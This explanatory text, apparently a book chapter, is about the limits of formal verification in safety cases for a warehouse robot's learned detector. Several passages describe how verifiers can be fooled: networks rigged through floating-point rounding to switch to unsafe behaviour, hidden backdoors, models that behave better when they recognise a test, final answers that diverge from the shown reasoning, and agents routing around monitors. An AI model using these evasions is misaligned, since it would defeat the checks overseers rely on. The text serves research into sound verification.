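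The verifier divides the Safety module's possible inputs into a certified region and the rest. The certified region covered 78.9% to 99.4% of the input space in the simulated tasks. Outside it, a program called a shield checks each action while the robot is operating and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in simulation when the shield was used. In one version of the indoor task, the robot reached its goal 68.2% of the time with the shield and 80.1% without it.

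They also tested a physical robot in 18 runs. The robot never collided when the shield was on, but collided in 27.8% of runs when it was off. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

The certificate is weaker than an ordinary proof because it establishes, with 99.99% confidence, only that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That percentage measures volume in the input space, but a robot doesn't encounter all inputs equally often. To account for this, Corsi and colleagues multiply the unsafe volume by the highest density of the robot's visits. If some inputs were 100 times as common as they would be under even visits to the whole space, the bound on the violation rate in the indoor task would be 0.005 × 100 × 0.789, or about 39%, where 0.789 is the certified share of the input space. The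 true rate could be far lower, but the certificate wouldn't establish that.

The only proven facts about the Controller itself are the limits on its output. It may still misinterpret an instruction or send the robot to the wrong place. Corsi and colleagues also exclude safety requirements that depend on understanding a scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

Even the claim that the robot avoids collisions needs further premises:

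- The laser scanner is accurate. If a ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 m, so a surface that the laser can't detect looks like open space.
- The properties cover every dangerous situation. As written, the "forward" property applies only if all three middle rays give short readings, so a thin table leg in front of one ray wouldn't trigger it.
- The robot moves as expected. In simulation it travels at most about 6 cm per step, so it can stop choosing "forward" before it covers 0.2 m. A faster robot would need a longer distance.

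The properties can also conflict. The robot must not turn left or go forward when an obstacle is close on its left, and must not turn right or go forward when one is close on its right. It has no other actions, so when obstacles are close on both sides, it violates a property whatever it does. Testing whether the properties can all be met at once, as with the aisle premises, would reveal this conflict.

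Despite these gaps, the design is worth copying. A rule about a distance reading needs no definition of "person", and engineers can test a laser scanner much more thoroughly than a large model's understanding.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat the numbers in a network as exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every step.

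Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the steps. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the gap between neighbouring numbers of that size is 8. This produces two different answers to the same sum:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard show that floating point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They constructed images that exploit these errors, and they caused the CROWN verifier to give a wrong result by changing the network. They conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

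Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds are correct for the ideal network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the deployed network may round differently. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and behave differently depending on it. Such a network could use the sum above as a switch, behaving well when the answer is 0 and badly when it is 1. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

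These are deliberate attacks. A team that trained its own detector is unlikely to have created such a switch by accident, but a team that downloaded one can't be as confident. Proving the property with a margin would help with accidental errors, for instance by proving that a score stays above 0.51 when the threshold is 0.50. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the deployed arithmetic correctly or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

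Rounding also causes trouble for the competition's judges, because a counterexample may break a property by a tiny amount on one computer and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the judges ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool received full points, but other tools that had "proved" the property weren't penalised, so contradictory answers could both score.

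### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is an ordinary program and can contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the judges penalised eight tools for 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from a new tool called Agate, whose developer reported a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Another 94 came from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Only false proofs would make an unsafe network look safe, and the published total doesn't separate them from faulty counterexamples.

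False proofs are hard to catch because the correct answer is usually unknown. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the judges accept the counterexample. If nobody finds one, the proof counts as correct. On the ViT set, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and received full marks, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. However, the designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. ACT's score could therefore reflect either a better method or a bug.

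SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, but it doesn't calculate guaranteed bounds. Its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It still received full marks on a set where 59 of the 60 properties were true.

Two of the problem sets test verifiers directly. One uses 3-SAT networks, which come from puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable. On its 100 problems, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN received one, although its team had proposed the set.

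As with proof checkers, a second verifier helps most if it shares little code with the first. For example, SuperSimple uses the same bound-calculating library as α,β-CROWN, so a fault in that library could affect both.

### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check unless the verifier also produces a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can verify.

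For the speed network, a certificate could list two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, with the formula for the output in each. However the verifier found them, a checker would need to confirm only that the cases cover all inputs and that each formula stays below the cap. The developers would have to trust the checker, as they trust the kernel of a proof assistant, but it can be a much smaller program than the verifier.

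Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so its current results don't depend on them. Certificates may also become very large when a proof needs many cases, and they address only mistakes in the verifier's reasoning. For example, if a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, a checker can accept it even though rounding changes what the deployed network does.

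A certificate also can't show that the developers verified the right network. One problem set in the competition concerns databases that use several small networks in a tree. The designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree because verifiers had trouble with the step that chooses between networks. This is reasonable for a competition, but a safety case would need another premise, that the verified network is the one in the robot.

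### What could be proved about the robot's detector

Suppose the developers keep one image from each of the 3,000 test approaches, taken when the person was 2.0 m away. The competition's results for a simplified object detector suggest that, if the robot's network is small enough, they could prove a statement like this for many of the images:

> The network's score for "person" is at least 0.51 for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of the stored image by at most 1/255 of the full range.

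This property is called local robustness. A proof of it covers far more images than anyone could test, and it rules out slight camera noise causing the network to miss the person in a stored image. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, the developers have found a weakness that ordinary tests might have missed.

But the proof covers only small changes to pictures of 40 people, so it doesn't establish the premise in the register, which is about people. A change of 1/255 can turn a pixel's brightness from 100 to 99 or 101. If the same person crouches or puts on a dark coat, many pixels change by much more. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, similarly criticizes robustness research for often studying small mathematical changes when real images change because of rain or fog.

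Proofs about physical movement can be just as narrow. One set in the competition allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering a centimetre of movement in one scene would take about 500 such ranges.

The developers could try to bring the proof closer to what the robot's camera might see by attaching a network that generates images. Another set in the competition does this for cars. A generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, another network estimates the distance, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the chosen distance. For the warehouse, the generator could produce pictures of people at 2.0 m in different clothes and postures. A proof would then cover every picture that the generator can make from the allowed settings. The developers would still need to support with tests the premise that these pictures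 include everything the camera might see.

The premise itself can't be a precondition of the proof, because that would require a mathematical definition of which images show a person. As Bollig remarks about recognising dogs and cats, anyone who could write such a definition probably wouldn't need a neural network.

The robustness result therefore belongs in the safety case as a separate proved claim, along with the network's version, the verifier's name and the premise about rounding. The detection premise stays in the register as unproved. To derive it from the robustness result, the developers would have to assume that every person the robot meets will look almost exactly like one of the 3,000 stored images, which is plainly false.

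## Premises about learned systems that formal verification cannot check

Calling the robot's detection premise "unproved" doesn't tell the developers whether to wait for a better verifier, collect more data or rewrite the claim. The right choice depends on which obstacle prevents the proof:

- Definition: nobody can write the property precisely enough to prove it.
- World: the premise is a fact about people, floors or future inputs.
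- Scale: the property is precise, but the network is too large for current methods.
- Principle: a theorem of logic rules out any method that works in every case.

Koomullil's tiers don't separate these obstacles, because almost any premise about a model's behaviour ends up in the fourth tier.

### Properties without an agreed definition

*Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle "semantic" properties because there is usually no formula for them. To define which images show a person, for example, engineers would need to decide whether mannequins, posters, reflections and an arm sticking out from behind a shelf count, then turn each decision into a rule about pixel brightness.

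Properties of text are harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. The premise "the model is honest" has the same problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

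The harm from a failure also depends on the setting. In an example from *Science of Safe AI*, a robot that spills water does less harm in a lab than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Developers often replace the vague property with a proxy, such as a score from a program that detects toxic language. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. For example, a chatbot trained to get low toxicity scores might learn to give dangerous advice politely.

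Another common substitute is a second language model that judges the first. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such a judge with a checker whose error rate has a proven limit. The checker tests whether AB = C, where A, B and C are grids of 0s and 1s. It picks a random column v of 0s and 1s and checks whether A(Bv) = Cv, then repeats this with a new v. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes both tests at most a quarter of the time, whatever the grids contain. Ten tests reduce that to less than one in a thousand. A language model judge has no such guarantee. It may judge 99% of replies correctly and still be confidently wrong about nearly every reply of one type, and asking it again may not help.

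A safety argument can sometimes avoid the undefined property by specifying the whole system instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work on self-driving cars, where engineers can define a safe car even though they can't define the correct output of its object detector. The warehouse robot's safety claim is similar, since "touches a person" concerns the positions of two bodies, not pixels. The missing definition is a problem only because the argument relies on the detector instead of something simpler, such as a laser scanner.

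### Facts about the world

Other premises are precise but concern things that mathematics can't establish, such as how people will behave next month. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without its test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they might drive more aggressively around them. Workers, too, might stand still for the robot in its first week and stop doing so by its third month, and no test before deployment could show this.

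Statistical guarantees depend on the world in the same way. *Science of Safe AI* notes that they assume a particular distribution of inputs and become unreliable when it changes. A proof that the detector misses at most one person in 10,000 on the day shift wouldn't cover workers in dark jackets on the night shift. A further difficulty is that the most capable models might recognise a test and behave better during it.

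One response is to build a world model, a program that predicts the consequences of each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys the research and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to make such a model safe. For example, if someone steps in front of the robot during one second in every thousand, a model that always predicts a clear path is right 99.9% of the time but misses every person. Errors can also enter through the sensors, the model's memory, the evaluation of plans, the robot's actions and later updates.

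Better verifiers can't turn facts about the world into theorems, so someone has to go and look.

### Networks too large for current methods

The networks in the verification competition are tiny compared with a language model. Researchers have proved some properties of language models, but these properties are much narrower than those a safety case usually needs.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt is acceptable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the replies as a branching tree, always continuing with the most probable unresolved branch. A fixed program called an oracle determines whether each complete reply is acceptable.

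Suppose that the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.12. The remaining 0.18 belongs to replies that haven't been checked, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.70 and 0.88. If the developers require at least 0.90, they have already proved that the model fails on this prompt. They don't need to check the remaining replies, which would be infeasible because a model with 150,000 tokens to choose from has more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible replies of 32 tokens.

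Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic language. For each task they used 300 prompts that included instructions designed to provoke bad replies, and called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.90. On toxicity, they proved that Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one. They found the smaller Qwen3-4B risky on 54 and safe on 142, and left the other 104 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes to check.

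These are real proofs about large models, but each one covers a single prompt and a reply of at most 16 or 32 tokens. They also depend on the oracle. For toxicity, the oracle is another neural network, Detoxify, so the proofs establish only that Detoxify probably won't flag the reply. A safety case can't use them as proof that the reply is probably not toxic, which would still require a definition of "toxic".

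The same method can test the premise that a model's answer will follow its reasoning, which people often rely on when they read that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases in which the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another.

A different approach is to shorten proofs by understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, that pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input would prove how accurate it is, but for four numbers between 0 and 63 that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who knows which internal calculations find the largest number can instead prove limits on the network's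 error for whole groups of inputs at once. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Nobody understands every detail of a network, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever is left unexplained. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained remainder that shifts the result up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the remainders mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for every remainder shifting the result the same way, for a total of 10, and that bound may be too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases, but a safety case would then have to treat the result as evidence, not proof.

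Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components of larger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method, along with later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation gives a tighter limit or a shorter proof. Grading explanations may be the method's best use for now. The guarantee covers average accuracy on a chosen distribution of inputs, so a network with 99% accuracy could still fail on every crouching person.

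### What passed tests can settle

Separating two kinds of statement helps show when logic itself makes a safety proof impossible, as is sometimes claimed. Logicians call "Some input makes the controller command more than 1.5 m/s" a Σ₁ ("sigma one") statement, and a single recorded run in which this happens proves it. "No input ever makes the controller command more than 1.5 m/s" is a Π₁ ("pi one") statement. One run can refute it, but passed tests can't prove it unless they cover every case. Four tests can settle what a simple four-position switch does, but even a million tests of a controller don't establish what it will do on the next input. As Kang and Kim point out, this asymmetry favours attackers, who need only one input that works.

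In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim use his theorem to show that no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. For example, a controller might run a calculation in the background and disable the brakes if the calculation ever finishes. A perfect safety checker could also determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The argument requires that at least one program breaks the safety rule, and that running a harmless calculation first neither breaks the rule nor prevents the later violation.

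For example, the calculation could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. The controller would be safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. The controller would pass every test for years whether or not it was safe.

Fortunately, nobody has to build a controller like that. Undecidability rules out one method that works for all programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that stays true throughout the run. For the robot's controller, it could be "the commanded speed is between 0 and 1.5 m/s":

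1. The property holds at the start, because the commanded speed is 0.
2. No step can break it, because the code never lowers the command below 0 and replaces any command above 1.5 with 1.5.
3. A state with this property can't violate the speed cap.

A safety proof covers every input and every run, however long. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory, so Kang and Kim recommend designing a system to be provably safe rather than building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

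Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. One could in principle check every state that a computer can reach, but in practice there are too many. For a controller with only 64 kilobytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than 157,000 digits.

A detector performs a fixed series of operations on each image and then stops, and a camera can produce only finitely many different images. Any computable property of the detector's output is therefore decidable in principle. If a safety case attributes the lack of a proof about a detector to undecidability, the reviewer should ask whether the real obstacle is scale or a missing definition.

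Undecidability is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, because there is no obvious limit on what those programs might be. The developers could use a monitor to block forbidden actions. Kang and Kim note that the developers must then show that every route by which the agent can act passes through the monitor, which is another statement about all cases.

### The claims in *The Alignment Trap*

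*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further, claiming that it is logically impossible to make AI perfectly safe through machine learning. Yao offers several theorems in support, but how much they show depends heavily on their conditions.

One theorem states that, in the space of all possible weights for a ReLU network, the robustly safe networks have measure zero, which means they take up no volume, just as a line has no area. Yao argues in a proof sketch that a tiny change in the weights can make a safe network unsafe. That is true of a network on the border between safe and unsafe, but a network with some margin can stay safe after small changes.

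The earlier speed network with three ReLUs is a counterexample. It outputs the faster of two requested speeds, neither above 1 m/s, and has to stay below 1.5 m/s. It has 13 weights and constants, counting those that are zero. Changing each of them by up to 0.01 raises the output by at most about 0.11 m/s, so all of these altered networks are safe too. They fill a small 13-dimensional box, so the set of safe networks has nonzero volume.

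Yao also sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This standard of safety is looser than the theorem's, but the result hardly supports the theorem, because a random sample would almost certainly have contained no such policies if they had zero volume. Even if safe networks are rare, developers don't choose weights at random, so rarity doesn't determine whether the network they have trained is safe.

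Another theorem is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. A network is perfectly safe exactly when it has no counterexample, so this result is equivalent to the NP-completeness of finding counterexamples and likewise concerns only the hardest networks.

Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a capable system will look for situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand proofs that cover every input. But the theorem is about the *network* that is hardest to verify, and the developers can choose an easier one. Yao's reply is stronger if someone else supplied the network because, as Yao describes, an attacker could use cryptography to hide a dangerous behaviour in it.

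According to Yao, the difficulty remains even if the developers tolerate some errors. However, the theorem applies only if the tolerated error rate is lower than the smallest possible rate above zero, which means tolerating no errors at all. For a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs that are all equally likely, the smallest possible rate above zero is one in 1,048,576.

Other arguments in the paper also depend on conditions that are easy to miss:

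- For any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails elsewhere. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the developers' network is such a policy.
- Only a minute fraction of possible behaviours are safe. The calculation assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe, whereas a robot can avoid a person by stopping, slowing down or turning.
- People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, so they can't list the rules for safety either. But a safety rule can be much simpler than the task. The rule that stops the FEARL robot from driving into an obstacle needs only three distance readings.

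Yao wrote that work on checking the core theorems in Lean was in progress. Even if that work succeeds, people will still have to judge whether real networks satisfy the theorems' hypotheses.

### The Kolmogorov-complexity argument

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them.

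In Hasan's paper, x describes one decision of an AI system, including its input, its output and the policy it must follow. P(x) means that the decision complies with the policy. The theorem considers any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every sufficiently large n, such a theory can't prove a statement of this form:

P(x) and K(x) > n

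Suppose the theory could prove, for some specific string x, that any program that prints x must be more than n = 1,000,000 digits long. One could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and prints the x it mentions. That program might be only a few thousand digits long, so the theory would have proved something false.

This argument is correct, but the statement is unprovable only because of its second half, "K(x) > n". If the policy allows everything, P(x) is trivially true, and the theory can prove it for every x, however complex. The theory still can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n". The theorem therefore doesn't show that P(x) is ever unprovable.

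Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above any given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, and it is false for many ordinary policies. If the policy is that the robot must request at most 1.5 m/s, the verifier only has to compare two numbers, even when the decision includes a very complex camera image.

Hasan recommends that a system attach a proof of compliance to each decision. This is good advice where possible, but if the paper's conclusion were right, complex decisions would have no such proofs. The paper also considers one decision at a time, so it doesn't address the claim that a network is safe for every input.

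### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts and definitions, as the debate over "guaranteed safe AI" shows. Dalrymple and colleagues use this name for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
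- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how well the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The theorem `robot_stops` is a small example. Its world model is the formula for the stopping distance, its specification is that this distance is less than the distance to the person, and its verifier is Lean.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, a black-box simulator trained on data is weak. A causal model that human experts have fully audited is stronger, and one with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics is stronger still. A system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

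Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with complete rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly compares asking for proofs about biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

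Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. One of their answers is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula is sensible, but it requires very low error rates. Suppose the robot's model makes ten predictions a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. Over an eight-hour shift, or 288,000 steps, the guarantee is only about 75%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about 3.5 in 100 million, and somebody would have to establish that rate by observation.

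The world model can also allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting it exactly. The robot's calculation, for example, assumes that people walk at up to 1.2 m/s. A wider range makes the robot more cautious. *Science of Safe AI* reports that workshop participants worried exaggerated worst cases could even make systems less safe. Workers might be tempted to switch off a robot's sensors if it keeps stopping for no reason.

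Modeling the world well enough for a safety proof may be harder than modeling it well enough to attack, because the proof has to cover every plan and an attacker needs only one that works. An AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that no person can audit. These problems weaken the bolder answer that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model.

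Their best answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

Supporters of formal verification who replied to Dickson accepted many of his specific points. They expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and argued that more powerful attackers would make proofs more necessary. They were right that proofs would become easier to produce. Kang and Kim describe OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Easier proofs help with scale, but Dickson's objection is mainly about how proofs relate to the world.

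Progress on world models has been slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally. It cites work that measures how far a learned model departs from its environment, but presents the combined approach as a vision for future research.

The two sides are closest on narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list mostly involves comparing strings of letters, but proving that it can't make anything harmful would require a model of biology that the critics say doesn't exist.

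Security experts also seem interested in proofs of narrow properties. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Its stated aim is to prevent specific actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. It seems reasonable to pursue such proofs now but be suspicious of any claim to have proved a general-purpose AI "harmless".

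### Recording the obstacle in the register

The developers can add to each premise's entry whatever prevents its formal verification, and some premises have more than one obstacle. The detection premise lacks a definition of "person", depends on what workers wear, and may involve a network too large to verify. A bigger computer would help only with the last. When the obstacle is scale, the entry should name the verifier the developers tried and the date, because a better one may appear within a year.

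| Obstacle | Example premise | Support that can replace proof |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The network recognises a person in any clothing or posture | Test images that several people have labelled, a clearly stated proxy, or a sensor that doesn't need the definition |
| World | Workers will behave around the robot next year as they do now | Observation in the warehouse, repeated after deployment |
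| Scale | The score for "person" stays above 0.51 wherever the camera moves within 1 cm | Proofs for part of the range, searches for counterexamples, or a small verified component with the final decision |
| Principle | Every program that an AI agent writes for the robot will respect the speed cap | A separate proof for each program before it runs, or a fixed speed limiter that no program can change |

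## Supporting and watching the premises that stay unproved

The robot's developers still need evidence for each labelled premise before the robot starts work, because labelling a premise doesn't make it more likely to be true. They also have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and they need a way to notice if a premise later stops being true.

### Weighing the evidence

Assurance 2.0's distinction between measured and useful claims also applies to the detector. The measured claim is "the network detected the person at 2.0 m or more in all 3,000 test approaches", and the useful claim is "the network detects every person in the path at 2.0 m or more". People often make mistakes when they infer the useful claim from the measured one.

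Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The measurements came only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The fuselage seemed to need the armour because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

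I. J. Good's measure of the weight of evidence, which came out of wartime codebreaking, uses the same two probabilities as Kemeny and Oppenheim's. It depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if the useful claim is true than if it is false:

log (P(e | c) / P(e | not c))

Zero and negative results mean the same as before, but this measure has no upper limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply this kind of reasoning to software testing, with made-up probabilities. In their model, correct software passes its tests with probability 0.9853 and incorrect software with probability 0.3307. Using logarithms to base 10, Good's measure is:

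log (0.9853 / 0.3307) = log 2.98 ≈ 0.47

Passing the tests therefore triples the odds that the software is correct. The final probability is 99.5%, but most of that comes from the model's assumptions, which imply about 98.5% before any testing.

Supporting one assumption can strengthen all the evidence that relies on it. The tests are weak partly because the argument assumes, without support, that the "test oracle", which decides whether each test result is right, is itself correct. Bloomfield and Rushby then require confidence that the specification is testable before testing begins. With this requirement, the chance that incorrect software passes falls to 13.33%, and Good's measure rises to about 0.87.

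The robot's 3,000 test approaches have a similar weakness. A perfect network would certainly pass them all, but a network that misses one person in 10,000 would pass them all about 74% of the time. Good's measure is log(1/0.74), or about 0.13, so the tests barely distinguish the two networks.

More tests of the same kind would raise confidence slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper shows that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is true. After 3,000 successes with people who weren't crouching, another 100 would be unsurprising, so 100 successes with crouching people would be more informative.

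### Indefeasibility

An argument meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasibility when "no credible new information would change the judgement". A belief can fail this standard even when it is held with high confidence. After 500 stops on a dry floor, an engineer might be 99% confident that the robot always brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more. If she would change her mind on hearing that cleaners mop the floor every night, her belief is defeasible, even if it is true. Once she has tested the brakes on wet floors, hearing about the cleaners would no longer change her mind.

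Some doubts will remain. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example in which designers have good evidence that a system only needs to tolerate two faults, but a third could still occur. They have to consider how likely a third fault is and how much harm it would do, and if they accept the risk, they have to record that decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort such residual risks into four classes:

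- Significant: the risk is too large to accept, so the developers must remove or reduce it.
- Minor: one such risk is acceptable, but many might not be.
- Manageable: a group of minor risks is acceptable, given their number and total severity.
- Negligible: even many similar risks together don't matter.

For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that analyses code might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

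People have to judge which information is "credible", but they can't consider doubts that haven't occurred to them. Boeing's engineers might well have felt sure of their assumptions about pilots, because they didn't consider several alerts occurring at once in their assessment. So a team's belief that it has met the standard is weak evidence that it has, which is another reason to ask a different team for a countercase.

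### Combining the doubts

Several small doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose the developers assign these probabilities that each of the robot's premises is false:

| Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Detector | 0.03 |
| Braking | 0.02 |
| People | 0.01 |
| Delay | 0.005 |
| Wheel-speed sensor | 0.005 |

The figure for people combines the register's two premises about them. It would be far too low for the original warehouse, so suppose the operator has since put up barriers and checked on video that they work. A doubt of 0.03 about the detector means the developers think there is a 3% chance that the premise, as worded, is false, not that the detector misses 3% of people.

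To see how the doubts combine, imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the facts. The detector premise is false in 30 of them, the braking premise in 20, the premise about people in ten, and the other two in five each. If no version contains more than one false premise, 70 versions have a problem and 930 don't. If the false premises overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 30 versions, which leaves 970 without a problem. The chance that all five premises are true is therefore:

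- at least 1 − (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005) = 0.93
- at most 1 − 0.03 = 0.97
- if the premises are independent, 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.932.

The first two figures are Fréchet bounds, which hold however the premises are related. The proof shows that the robot stops if all the premises are true. Leaving aside doubts about the model and the proof checker, confidence in the safety claim should therefore be at least 0.93. It could be above 0.97, because the robot has a margin and may stop in time even when a premise is false.

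A shared cause can make several premises fail together. For example, an electrical fault might slow the brakes' response and also make the wheel-speed sensor read low. When failures coincide like this, the chance that all the premises are true rises from 0.932 towards 0.97, but the robot has to handle two errors at once when something does go wrong.

Shared causes matter much more when one device is a backup for another. Suppose the developers add a laser scanner that can stop the robot without the network, and their doubt about it is 0.02. If the two devices fail independently, the chance that both are inadequate is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. If dust can blind both, that chance could be as high as 0.02, more than 30 times greater. The developers can safely use the lower bound for premises that must all be true, but they need evidence of independence before they multiply the doubts about a device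 and its backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding or multiplying in this way throughout an argument, but no longer recommend it for general use. In a large argument, the calculated confidence soon becomes very low. With 20 premises and a doubt of 0.05 about each, the lower bound on confidence is zero. They now choose a formula based on why the smaller claims support the larger one, and still use the older calculations in some cases where every claim is needed. The robot's argument needs all five premises, so the bounds are appropriate here.

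### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Not everyone thinks such calculations should influence a safety decision. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

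Some techniques for calculating confidence in an argument can hide a serious gap. If 19 of an argument's 20 claims have strong support and one has almost none, these techniques still give high confidence in the conclusion. In other cases, the result depends on how the author divides up the argument. If one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, their average is 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten claims with 95% confidence each raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

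A third example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%. Confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

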